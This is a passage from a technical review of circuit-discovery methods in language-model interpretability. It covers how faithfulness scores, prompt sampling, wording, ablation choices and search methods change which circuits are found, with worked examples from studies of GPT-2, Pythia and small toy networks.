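G is how strongly the model favours the right verb, measured as a difference in log probability. G_avg is its value when the circuit is set to its average values, G_swap is its value when the circuit gets its signals from the sentence with the opposite grammatical number, and G_other is its value when the model runs that other sentence in full. With G = 3.48, G_avg = 0.76, G_swap = −2.29 and G_other = −3.48, necessity is (G − G_avg)/G = 2.72/3.48, or 78%, and sufficiency is (G − G_swap)/(G − G_other) = 5.77/6.96, or 83%.

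Sufficiency resembles the usual faithfulness score, except that components outside the circuit can respond to the swapped signals and help produce the answer. So a sufficiency of 83% doesn't mean the 19 parts could do the task alone. The circuit also worked on other kinds of sentence, including relative clauses and natural examples from Wikipedia, where necessity was 73% and sufficiency 82%. It failed on some sentences with an added adverb. Yao and colleagues chose the circuit's parts partly by hand and don't present it as the model's complete mechanism for agreement.

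A circuit found at the end of training therefore may not be the one that first produced the skill. The researchers tracked only one sentence pattern through training, so their test may have missed other differences between the early and late circuits. For example, the later circuit might handle other sentences better, even though accuracy on this pattern fell slightly.

Yao and colleagues suggest that the early, more diffuse circuit serves as a scaffold for the later one. This is similar to the claim about induction heads and function-vector heads, and the evidence for it so far is that the diffuse circuit appears first. One could test it directly by preventing the layer-15 heads from carrying the subject's number during early training and checking whether the layer-13 head still takes over.

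## Whether the same skill yields the same circuit again

Yao and colleagues found that training can replace one agreement circuit with another. Once training ends, the weights are fixed, so if a circuit is how the model performs a skill, researchers should find it again when they use new prompts, change the wording or choose other reasonable settings. Often they find a different circuit instead. But a search can return different graphs even when the computation is the same, so we first need to know how much two graphs differ when nothing important has changed.

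### New prompts of the same kind

Even a fresh sample of prompts from the same source can change the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a copying task in five Pythia models. The model reads five random words, a sixth word, ten unrelated words and then the first five again, and it has to produce the sixth. The researchers ran ACDC three times on each kind of prompt, with new prompts each time. The circuits had an average IoU of 0.795 in the 70-million-parameter model, but only 0.385 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model. For two circuits of equal size, an IoU of 0.385 means that 56% of each circuit's edges are also in the other. Yet every circuit in the four larger models kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy. Circuits made of whole components, like those in Li and Subramani's study, can look more stable, partly because they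 tend to contain the same MLPs.

Some of this variation comes from errors in scoring the edges. EAP-IG gives equal weight to the gradients at K steps between the corrupted prompt and the clean one. But the signal on an edge may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) propose a method called CEAP, which weights each gradient by how far the signal moves in that step:

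EAP-IG score = (a_K − a_0)/K · Σ g_k

CEAP score = Σ g_k · (a_{k+1} − a_k)

Here a_k is the signal at step k and g_k is the gradient there. Suppose the signal rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 1, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the gradient is 3. EAP-IG gives (1.0/2) × (1 + 3) = 2.0. CEAP gives 1 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.2, which is the true change in the output if it rises at those rates. Wu and colleagues prove that when the output is a sum of separate branches, a score like CEAP's always ranks the branches by the size of their effects, while EAP-IG's score doesn't always do so. The proof doesn't cover parts that interact, such as a head and its backup.

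Researchers compared two methods for finding circuits, CEAP and EAP-IG, on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, using four sets of 1,000 prompts for each of three tasks. The circuits that CEAP found from different prompt sets overlapped at least about as much as EAP-IG's, and often more. So CEAP's better estimate makes the circuit depend less on the sample of prompts.

### Why a single prompt says little

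Wu and colleagues show that checking a circuit on one prompt at a time doesn't avoid sampling problems. They measure unfaithfulness as |1 − F|, where F is the usual faithfulness score, so 0 is best. For one agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, a circuit of 31 edges had an unfaithfulness of 0.267, but adding more edges raised it to about 80 at one point.

This happens mostly because F divides by the difference between the full model's scores on the clean and corrupted prompts. If a circuit's output is off by 0.1 and that difference is 0.5, unfaithfulness is 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. If the difference is only 0.005, the same error gives an unfaithfulness of 20. Prompts with small differences did tend to have the worst unfaithfulness, even though the circuit's actual error on them tended to be smaller.

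The number of edges also matters. When the model responds strongly to a prompt, a few important edges supply most of the extra effect. When it responds weakly, the effect is spread over more edges, so a circuit of fixed size misses a larger share of it.

A good score on a single prompt can be a coincidence, since the circuit's output may pass through the right value as edges are added and then move away again. Wu and colleagues consider the variation between prompts largely harmless. That seems right for the extreme values, but the variation still matters because an average over many prompts can hide some on which the circuit really fails.

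### New words in the same pattern

Bayat Makou and colleagues also varied how common the words were. They sorted words into four bands by frequency in the training data, matched the bands for word length, and added a fifth condition with words from all four. Three runs per condition in each of five models gave 75 circuits. Circuits from different bands overlapped slightly less than circuits from the same band. The difference in IoU was 0.013 to 0.032 and was statistically reliable in every model. One could read this as a sign that the model copies rare and common words differently.

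To test this, the researchers took the edges that appeared in all five conditions as a core and added the edges found in only one band's circuits. Specialised edges should help mainly with their own band, but these raised accuracy on the other conditions by 81% to 97% as much as on their own, depending on the model. Adding the same number of random edges did very little. Only 1% to 2% of the extra edges recurred across runs. Edges shared by most conditions were enough for at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model. Bayat Makou and colleagues call this pattern phantom specialisation, because the graphs look specialised but the computation doesn't seem to be.

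Redundancy could explain why the circuits differ. ACDC may keep only some of several equivalent routes, and small differences between prompts could determine which ones it keeps. If so, more than one circuit can be valid even for the same data and method.

The tests might have failed to find specialisation only because they were too weak, so the researchers trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and answer from memory after another. Ablations confirmed that the two rules used different groups of components in six of these models, and the same tests detected the difference. The researchers also swapped internal signals between prompts from different bands and found them interchangeable. A smaller study of subject–verb agreement gave similar results.

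The extra edges still helped their own band slightly more, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points, although this advantage was no longer significant with mean ablation. The graphs also combine all token positions, so they can't show whether rare words make the model move information between places in the text.

This study also shows that a loose test can hide such problems. When testing a circuit, some researchers keep all the outgoing edges of its components instead of only the edges that the search selected. Doing so here raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

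### New wordings

Rephrasing a prompt can require more from the model than replacing individual words in it. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made 32 variants of four tasks: seven of the indirect-object task, 17 of entity binding, five of addition and three of copying a repeated sequence. In a typical entity-binding prompt, the model reads which box holds a key and which holds a rose, then has to name what is in one of them. The variants change the complexity (three people instead of two), the syntax (passive instead of active) or the subject matter (letters instead of names).

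For each variant, they used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit and kept the top 5% of edges. They then compared pairs of variants that differ in just one of these three ways. To see whether circuit i works on variant j, they compared it with j's own circuit on 200 new prompts:

shortfall = F(circuit j on variant j) − F(circuit i on variant j)

Transfer fails if the shortfall is larger than the estimated noise. The table combines results from GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, but the entity-binding pairs come only from Llama and Qwen, and the addition pairs only from Llama.

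| Task | Transfers both ways | One way only | Neither way | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 | 21 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 | 101 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Sequence copying | 9 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 | 136 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transfer both ways, but three-quarters of the pairs are from entity binding, so the total mainly reflects that task. Some entity-binding variants differ only in which item the prompt asks about. In Qwen, the circuit for the first item had a faithfulness of 0.93 on its own prompts and 0.27 on prompts about the eighth item. Copying transferred in all nine cases, which fits Bayat Makou and colleagues' results.

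Rai and colleagues consider the seven pairs that fail to transfer in either direction their strongest evidence for different mechanisms within one task. These pairs had a median IoU of 0.45, compared with 0.55 for pairs that transfer one way and 0.54 for pairs that transfer both ways. Some of this gap may come from the difference in tasks, because four of the seven pairs are from the indirect-object task, while most pairs in the other two groups are from entity binding. Overlap evidently doesn't predict whether a circuit will transfer in one direction or both.

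The 86 pairs that transfer only one way are harder to interpret. A harder variant might use the easier one's mechanism plus an extra step, so that its circuit handles both. But one-way transfer can also occur without any sign of a different mechanism. In the largest model Bayat Makou and colleagues tested, circuits for the two rarer bands were correct on 92.1% of the prompts with more common words, while circuits for the more common words were correct on only 71.7% of the prompts with rarer ones. They attribute this to the rare-word circuits being larger. Rai and colleagues avoid that problem by fixing the circuit size.

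However, they estimated the noise by resampling the test prompts, not by repeating the search. Two circuits for the *same* wording, found on different prompts, might also fall short of each other by more than this estimate. The seven failures would be more convincing if Rai and colleagues had shown that such pairs pass.

### Two mechanisms in one circuit

If a task involves several mechanisms, a single circuit can hide them. Rai and colleagues showed this by mixing two tasks in equal parts and searching for one circuit. The table shows faithfulness in Llama for addition and entity binding.

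| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit does both tasks at least as well as the separate circuits, so you can't tell from its scores that it combines two tasks. Of its edges, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. It looks like a combination of the two circuits rather than a newly found common mechanism.

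Rai and colleagues suggest scoring every edge for each prompt, clustering prompts with similar scores, and then finding a circuit for each cluster. The clusters separated different tasks perfectly. For the seven pairs of variants whose circuits failed in both directions, the method also put most prompts from the two variants into different clusters, but only four pairs showed a clear pattern in which different circuits worked on different variants. Random grouping produced some such pattern in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, clustering was not consistently better than random grouping, so the method mainly finds large differences.

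Wu and colleagues also found that circuits depend on wording. They made a separate circuit for each of 1,000 agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be unattainable, because people can phrase the task in endless ways.

The evidence is mainly overlap, which is too weak to support this conclusion. The sentence patterns also differ in what the model must do to choose the verb. "The farmers that the guard" ends with the noun that determines the verb, so the information about number is already in the last position. In "The guard from the farms", attention has to carry that information past another noun. We should expect different edges in these two cases even if the model represents number in the same way.

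Wu and colleagues also examined models trained to have very few nonzero weights, which might force them to reuse one circuit. As the weights became sparser, the circuits for different wordings overlapped more, but so did the circuits for different tasks, to a similar extent. Perhaps these models just use the same parts for more tasks.

### Telling two mechanisms from two drawings of one

A search might return different graphs for "The keys to the cabinet" and "The keys that the man lost" either because the model uses two mechanisms or because the search represents one mechanism with two different graphs. Researchers could start to tell which by repeating the search several times for each sentence pattern. If repeated searches on one pattern differ as much as searches on different patterns, the difference between patterns is weak evidence for two mechanisms.

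Researchers could then ablate the edges that appear in only one of the graphs. If the two patterns rely on separate mechanisms, ablating the edges unique to each graph should impair only that graph's pattern, a result called a double dissociation. If the edges are spare routes for a common mechanism, ablating them should affect both patterns similarly or affect neither.

A further test is to insert the signal for a plural subject from a sentence of the first pattern into a singular sentence of the second. If the model switches from "is" to "are", the two patterns use a compatible representation at that point, even if their graphs differ. If the model doesn't switch, but the same exchange works between two sentences of the same pattern, the representations may differ.

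Rai and colleagues tested transfer between wordings but didn't carry out the rest of this programme. Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated the search and exchanged signals, but their main study changed only the words within a fixed pattern. The two groups' results therefore don't contradict each other. Models may well process rare and common words alike while using partly different mechanisms for the first and eighth items in a list.

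### Heads that name the task

Two wordings of a task can also share one part of a mechanism and differ in another. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares instructions, such as "The capital city of Japan is", with examples, such as "Korea: Seoul; Japan:". The researchers converted each attention head's output directly into the words it most promotes. Some heads promoted words for the task rather than the answer. One head in Llama-3.1-8B promoted "cities" when the task was to name capitals and "companies" when it was to name a product's maker.

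They call these lexical task heads. A head qualifies on a prompt if at least one of its top ten words is on a prepared list of words for the task. It qualifies for a prompting style if this happens on at least 10% of the prompts. Across 17 tasks, counting only prompts that the model answered correctly, an average of 73% of a task's lexical task heads were shared between instructions and examples.

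This figure is not comparable with the overlap of two circuits. The researchers selected heads because their outputs name the task, so they compared only heads that seemed to share a function. The criteria are also loose, since a head can count as shared if it names the task in only a tenth of the prompts in each style.

The patching experiment is better evidence. Yang and colleagues averaged the heads' outputs over prompts of one style, strengthened them and inserted them into prompts such as "Japan:", which don't say what the task is. Accuracy rose by similar amounts whether the outputs came from instructions or examples, but outputs from a related task, such as naming currencies, didn't have this effect. The heads therefore carry a signal for the task that works across both styles. This signal restored from about 10% to 90% of the performance, depending on the task, so for some tasks it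 explains only a small part. Yang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Davidson and colleagues, which found that instructions and examples have mostly different function-vector heads.

Wording also affected how strongly the lexical task heads responded. They were more active on prompts that the model answered correctly, and strengthening their output corrected some of its wrong answers. This suggests another reason why circuits change with wording, since a search that keeps only the strongest edges could drop a head that responds more weakly to one wording.

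### A guarantee of stability

If some parts of a circuit appear in only some searches, researchers could keep only the parts that recur. *Certified Circuits*, by Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), turns this idea into a method with a mathematical guarantee. The method makes 1,000 random subsamples of a dataset, deleting each prompt with probability p, and searches for a circuit in each. It includes a component or edge in the final circuit if the share of searches that select it is reliably above a threshold τ, and excludes it if the share that leave it out is above τ. Otherwise, it abstains, which also keeps the part out of the circuit.

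To see where the guarantee comes from, suppose that someone changes r prompts in the dataset. With probability p^r, a subsample contains none of the changed prompts, and the search gives the same result as before. The share of votes for a part can therefore change by at most 1 − p^r. If the share was above τ, it will stay above one half as long as

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

Solving for r gives the formula in the paper:

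r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, the default values for image models, the formula gives 1.17, so the guarantee covers a change to one example. Anani and colleagues report that larger datasets support values of r up to 59. At τ = 0.95, an r of 59 would require deleting about 99% of the examples before each search.

The theorem states that a part's status stays the same after any such change, but the argument supports only the weaker claim that the part keeps a majority. Suppose the search selects an edge whenever the subsample contains at least one of six particular prompts. With p = 0.6, the edge's true share of the votes is 1 − 0.6⁶, or 95.3%, so it is in the circuit. If one of the six prompts is deleted, the share falls to 1 − 0.6⁵, or 92.2%. That is still a large majority, but it is below the 95% threshold, so the method would now abstain.

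The method is still useful in practice. In GPT-2 small, certified circuits matched the 100% accuracy of the best EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges on the indirect-object task and 75% fewer on naming a later year. On a harder version of the indirect-object task with unfamiliar prompts, certified circuits got 91% right, compared with 85% for the EAP-IG circuits.

Still, the guarantee covers only a limited number of edits to one dataset, and rewriting every prompt would far exceed any of these limits. The guarantee also assumes that the search method and its settings stay the same, so if EAP-IG consistently overrates an edge, voting will keep it. Voting also wouldn't separate two mechanisms in a dataset that mixes addition with entity binding, because most random subsamples would contain both tasks and the searches could keep returning the same mixed circuit.

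### Other defensible settings

Two researchers can study the same prompts and still choose different kinds of ablation, scores or search methods. In 2024, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders found that seemingly minor choices in how researchers ablate the rest of the model could change faithfulness scores a great deal, so a score partly reflects those choices. The search method matters too. In the larger Pythia models that Bayat Makou and colleagues studied, EAP-IG's circuits recovered only 2% to 15% of the model's accuracy, while ACDC's recovered 79% to 99% at the same sizes.

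In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven choices together on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, using the software that Miller and colleagues had released. The choices were the search objective (seven options), ablation type (seven), corrupted prompts (four), evaluation score (four), circuit-size threshold (three), prompt variant (two) and random sample of prompts (five). All the options came from published software. Mahale fixed the analysis plan of 18,480 combinations in advance. One search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840 combinations, and only 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold.

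A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short claim about whether the behaviour depends mainly on early, middle or late layers, and whether the circuit is sparse, moderate or distributed. Two randomly chosen circuits gave different claims 73.2% of the time. The most common claim was "early layers, distributed" (41.1%), followed by "late layers, sparse" (28.5%). Mahale is interested in the technical documentation that the EU AI Act requires for high-risk systems, where two competent analysts ought to reach compatible conclusions.

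The evaluation score had the largest influence, but even with the same score the claims differed in 59.4% of pairs. Some disagreement between scores is expected, because one of the four, comprehensiveness, tests whether the circuit is necessary, while another tests whether it is sufficient, and the two need not lead to the same edges. Comprehensiveness was the score used for 52% of the circuits that remained, because far more circuits failed the threshold under the other scores.

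Circuit size explains even more of the low overlap. The circuits ranged from 10 edges to 10,000, and about 18% of all pairs compare a circuit of the smallest size with one of the largest. Such a pair can't have an IoU above 0.001, so Mahale's finding that the median pair shares only 4% of its edges is less striking than it sounds. A fairer comparison uses circuits of the same size and considers only the conclusions about layers drawn from them. These conclusions differed in 27.1% of pairs, compared with 38.2% for random circuits. The searches therefore do better than chance, but reasonable analysts could still disagree more than a quarter of the time about which layers matter most.

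Changing the sample of prompts or the prompt variant made almost no difference to the claims. This doesn't conflict with the larger effects of wording in the other studies, because there were only two variants and the claims were so broad.

Mahale also responds to the objection that the circuits may be interchangeable, as phantom specialisation would suggest. Interchangeable circuits should get the same prompts right and wrong. The two circuits agreed on 60.3% of prompts, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and is 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.015. It stayed below 0.05 for every circuit size. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable.

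This answers the objection only in part. At some sizes the circuits got only about half the prompts right, so we can learn little from them about whether accurate circuits are equivalent. The most accurate sizes averaged 95%, but kappa is hard to interpret there too. Two circuits that each get 95% right and make their mistakes independently would agree on about 90% of prompts and still have a kappa of zero. They could share a mechanism and differ only in which difficult prompts they fail. Bayat Makou and colleagues' claim is about circuits that retain most of the model's accuracy, all found with one method. To test it under Mahale's wider range of settings, researchers would need to keep only the accurate circuits and check whether edges unique to one can make up for those missing from another.

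## Tests where the mechanism is known, and proofs

When two accurate circuits for the same task differ, researchers usually can't check which one is right, because they have no independent knowledge of how the model does the task. They can check in networks small enough to examine completely, and in networks built to use a known mechanism. In both kinds of network, several circuits can get top scores for faithfulness even though they imply different accounts of how the network works. Statisticians would say that the mechanism isn't identifiable from such a score, meaning that the score fits more than one explanation.

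### Two pathways

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal nodes, A and B, each copy it, and the output Y is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

If we keep A and set B to zero, the output still equals X, so the circuit {A} is perfectly faithful. So are {B} and {A, B}. If we prefer smaller circuits, {A} and {B} tie. Swapping the two nodes doesn't change the network, so no rule that treats them alike can break the tie.

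We can tell the candidate circuits apart by forcing one node to a value and comparing the network's output with each circuit's prediction. A circuit that omits a node predicts that forcing that node has no effect. Each cell in the table gives the output for X = 0 and then for X = 1.

| Intervention | Full network | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| A forced to 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
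| A forced to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| B forced to 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| B forced to 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |

Only {A, B} is right in every row. Ablating one node at a time in the full network would have missed both nodes, as it misses other redundant routes. {A} would fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues used for the indirect-object circuit, because removing A breaks the circuit {A} but not the full network.

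If some candidate fits perfectly, adding interventions to the test may reduce the number of candidates that do, but can't increase it. We know which nodes to force in this example, but in a language model, where backup heads may take over only on some prompts, finding the interventions that separate the candidates is an unsolved problem.

A good score doesn't even guarantee that a mechanism exists. *The Dead Salmons* takes its title from a 2009 study that put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The paper recommends running the same analysis on networks with random weights as a control. In one such test, simple classifiers using any layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive from negative film reviews much better than by guessing. But they did not do reliably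 better than classifiers using 100 randomised copies of the model. Researchers could test circuits in a similar way, by comparing the score of a circuit from the trained model with the scores of circuits that the same search finds in randomised copies.

### Every explanation of a small network

The two-pathway network is artificial, but training can also produce networks with many explanations. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks on logical functions and listed the possible explanations. Their main example has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. XOR can be computed in several ways, such as "(a or b) and not (a and b)" or "(a and not b) or (b and not a)".

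They ran every possible subnetwork by itself and found 85 that always gave the right answer. They then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11. The neuron computes "or" if we count 1 and above as "true", but "and" if we count only 2 as "true". The 85 circuits averaged 536 consistent readings each, or about 45,500 in total.

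Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with an algorithm and looking for neurons that behave like its intermediate steps. If the match is right, copying those neurons' values from another input should affect the output in the same way as changing the corresponding step in the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried passed this test perfectly, with 159 different matches between steps and neurons in total. Forcing A to 1 in the two-pathway example is the same kind of intervention, so interventions that single out one explanation in a simple case can still leave several candidates in a slightly larger one.

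These totals overstate the number of substantively different explanations. The search didn't require circuits to be minimal, so a circuit with a superfluous connection counts separately from the same circuit without it. Méloux and colleagues also count the same algorithm in two places as two incompatible explanations. But both algorithms succeeded, and they give conflicting explanations of what the network computes.

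The implications for language models are unclear because network size and the number of functions learned had opposite effects. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, although the effect levelled off after four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks, but each part also has far more to do. The problem isn't limited to logic gates, since the last few layers alone of a somewhat larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 working circuits.

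### Low-overlap circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched for alternative circuits in GPT-2. They trained a mask over the edges, setting every excluded edge to zero, and then trained a second mask with a penalty for reusing the first mask's edges. For the indirect-object task, this produced circuits of 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both always ranked the right name above the wrong one, but they shared only 96 edges, an IoU of 0.04. Random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other datasets, covering grammar and code completion, pairs of circuits had an IoU between 0.05 and 0.11, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

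Chen, Jin and colleagues conclude that GPT-2 contains several mechanisms for the task, all active in normal operation, but one of their own checks counts against this. When they removed the 1,158-edge circuit and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, about the level of guessing. The rest of the model still included 93% of the 1,289-edge circuit, which is 100% accurate by itself. So in the intact model, the two circuits don't work like the independent routes in the two-pathway example, where B still gives the right answer after we remove A. Either the shared edges are essential to both circuits, or edges outside the circuits cause errors when one circuit is missing.

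Across 20 searches, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, or 0.15% of the edges that appeared in any. The paper treats this as evidence that there is no common core, but the 11 edges seem to form one, since a circuit made of them alone got over 90% of the prompts right. Adding more circuits can never increase the number of edges they all share, and 20 random sets of edges, each as large as these circuits, would almost certainly share none.

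Chen, Jin and colleagues then reduced these 11 edges to three, which still got 86.7% right. The three edges run from the token encodings to the first MLP, from there to the value input of one attention head in layer 10, and from that head to the logits. This head is one of Wang and colleagues' two negative name movers, so in the intact model it works against the right answer.

The head probably gives the right answer in this circuit because its query and key inputs are zero, which makes it attend equally to every token so far. "John" occurs twice and "Mary" once, so the head lowers the logit of "John" more. If this is correct, the three-edge circuit solves the task by counting names, which it can do only because the ablation changed how the head attends. The circuit's high accuracy is therefore not evidence that GPT-2 does the task this way.

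The paper also argues that no single one of the three edges is necessary. Removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy above 99%, while removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is puzzling, because removing one edge already breaks the chain, so the further damage from removing a second must come from some other route. Searches that excluded all three edges found no circuit with accuracy above 80% for the whole task, but they found good circuits for each of its two sentence patterns separately. Within one pattern, however, the right name is always in the same place. It comes first in "Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and second if the sentence starts with "John and Mary". A circuit could therefore get every prompt in one pattern right without detecting which name occurs twice.

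Stricter requirements led to more similar circuits. The least similar pair had an IoU of 0.06 when another mask-learning method only required circuits to favour the right name, and 0.34 when it required them to match GPT-2's whole output distribution. Like the extra interventions in the two-pathway example, the stricter requirement seems to have ruled out some candidates, although circuits with an IoU of 0.34 can still differ greatly.

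Chen, Jin and colleagues offer a mathematical explanation for the variety. Their argument assumes that each edge adds a roughly fixed amount to the difference between two logits. One edge that adds 3 then has the same effect as two others that add 2 and 1. Just 30 edges have more than a billion subsets, so many subsets must have nearly equal totals, and small differences between totals don't change which name has the higher logit. The argument shows why many subgraphs could preserve the answer, but not that each subgraph is a separate mechanism.

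### Alternatives among twelve neurons

The three-edge circuit's score depended on which of two names ranked higher. Such a threshold can also make one mechanism look like several. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions with an intermediate step. For "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", the intermediate answer is "Simba" and the final answer is "Scar". For each question, Yavuz selected 12 MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the intermediate step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). In 28 of 32 cases, the model then preferred the intermediate answer. Replacing the activations of random neurons never had this effect.

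Twelve neurons have only 4,096 subsets, so Yavuz tested every subset. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preference. This happened more often when the model was less sure of the right answer. Such pairs existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the right answer led by less than 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 where it led by more. The evidence is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, and the same questions recur across models.

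The pattern may largely be due to arithmetic, because Yavuz found that the neurons' effects are roughly additive. If 12 neurons together reduce the lead by 6 logits, they can be split into two groups that each overcome a lead of 2, but not into two that each overcome a lead of 4. We would therefore see more alternatives at smaller leads even if all 12 neurons contributed to a single mechanism.

An experiment on capital cities in a smaller model shows how zero ablation can exaggerate the role of a group of neurons. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect, and the result held for new questions. But replacing the 12 activations with those from other capital questions had almost no effect, because these neurons have nearly the same values on every question. The model depends on their constant output, and there is no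 sign that they carry information about a particular capital.

### When the score favours the worse circuit

If several circuits are available, researchers need a score that chooses well among them. The comparisons of equal-sized circuits by Geng and colleagues covered 14 tasks. In four of them, researchers had already described a circuit in a pretrained model. The other ten come from InterpBench, a 2024 collection of small transformers with circuits specified in advance. The study measures each circuit in two ways:

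- F, the faithfulness score, measures how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's on 100 prompts, under resampling, mean ablation or zero ablation.
- Q, the behavioural score, is the share of answers on 100 other prompts that match the full model's, always under resampling. (For the later-year task, it is the share of answers that name a later year.)

Let B be the circuit with the better behaviour and W the one with the worse. The faithfulness score misranks the pair if

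Q(B) > Q(W) but F(W) > F(B)

For circuits that search methods found in the pretrained models, the misranking rates under resampling were 13.2% to 24.4%, well below the 50% expected from chance. Choosing the wrong circuit in a misranked pair lowered Q by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, depending on the search method. Each Q combines 100 prompts with three replacement signals, so one point is about three answers, and many of these pairs were probably close to a tie.

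Zero ablation led to much worse choices. In the experiment with edited circuits on the later-year task, it raised the misranking rate from 4.4% to 53.4%, and the wrongly chosen circuit was 25.5 points worse on average. In one InterpBench model, the score under zero ablation misranked 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and an edited variant. The wrongly chosen circuit was 61 points worse on average, so a circuit that had lost most of the behaviour could outscore the true mechanism. With resampling, at most 9.3% of such comparisons were misranked in any InterpBench task.

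Q also comes from a model with most of its signals replaced, so it too is subject to context distortion. In nine of the ten InterpBench tasks, the circuits that EAP-IG found had a higher average Q than the known circuit of the same size, for example 100% compared with 97.8%. The differences are small, but if we used Q to decide which circuit was the mechanism, we would often reject the correct one. The study acknowledges that a circuit can match the model's answers without being its mechanism, so misranking is a failure to predict behaviour under resampling.

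Even when a mechanism is known, more than one list of edges can describe it. To represent the InterpBench circuits in their graph, Geng and colleagues had to keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, because copying only the listed edges could have left out part of the known computation. In one task, this increased the number of edges from 30 to 587.

Geng and colleagues reversed 96 of 100 misrankings by restoring intact signals. They used only pairs that differed by at least half a point of Q and were also misranked on new prompts. For each pair, they tried up to 50 random selections, restoring between 5% and 80% of the possible groups of connections. The successful restorations also worked on the new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the groups was enough, and these were typically the excluded inputs to a single component.

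The replaced signals therefore affect which circuit scores higher. With so many attempts per pair, some reversals might have occurred by chance, and running the same search on correctly ranked pairs would show how many to expect. Scoring every circuit in an intact context would introduce a different bias, because a restored signal may carry information that the circuit couldn't have computed.

### Formal guarantees

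Part of the difficulty is that a faithfulness score covers only the prompts and replacement signals that researchers happened to use. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to cover a whole range of them. They join the full network and the circuit into one larger network and apply a verifier, which is software that calculates limits on a network's output over a continuous region of inputs. The verifier can prove two kinds of guarantee:

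- Input robustness means that the circuit's output stays within a fixed distance δ of the full network's for every input close to a set of examples.
- Patching robustness means that, on the examples themselves, the output stays within δ whatever values the excluded components take, as long as some input in the region could produce those values.

Patching robustness partly addresses context distortion, because the result no longer depends on one choice of replacement signal. But it does not show that the circuit works as it does in the intact network.

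The researchers tested small image-recognition networks on four datasets. Depending on the dataset, only 10% to 47% of circuits chosen by ordinary sampling were input-robust throughout the region. Of the circuits chosen with zero or mean ablation, 33% to 63% were patching-robust. Searches that used the verifier always produced robust circuits of similar size. But in one of the networks, finding an input-robust circuit this way took about 50 minutes on average, compared with a quarter of a second for the ordinary search.

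Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models. Language adds a further problem, because the region around a prompt would contain small changes to the numbers that encode its tokens, and most of those changes don't correspond to any other words. A proof for that region would not cover a rephrased prompt.

The paper also distinguishes four kinds of minimality. Its example is a network with two binary inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six nodes:

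v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ xor x₂, v₆ = 0

The output is the XOR of all six. Equal values cancel in an XOR, so v₂ cancels v₃, v₄ cancels v₅, and the output is x₂.

| Kind of minimality | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | There is at least one part whose removal breaks it | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single part breaks it | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
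| Subset-minimal | Removing any part or combination of parts breaks it | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

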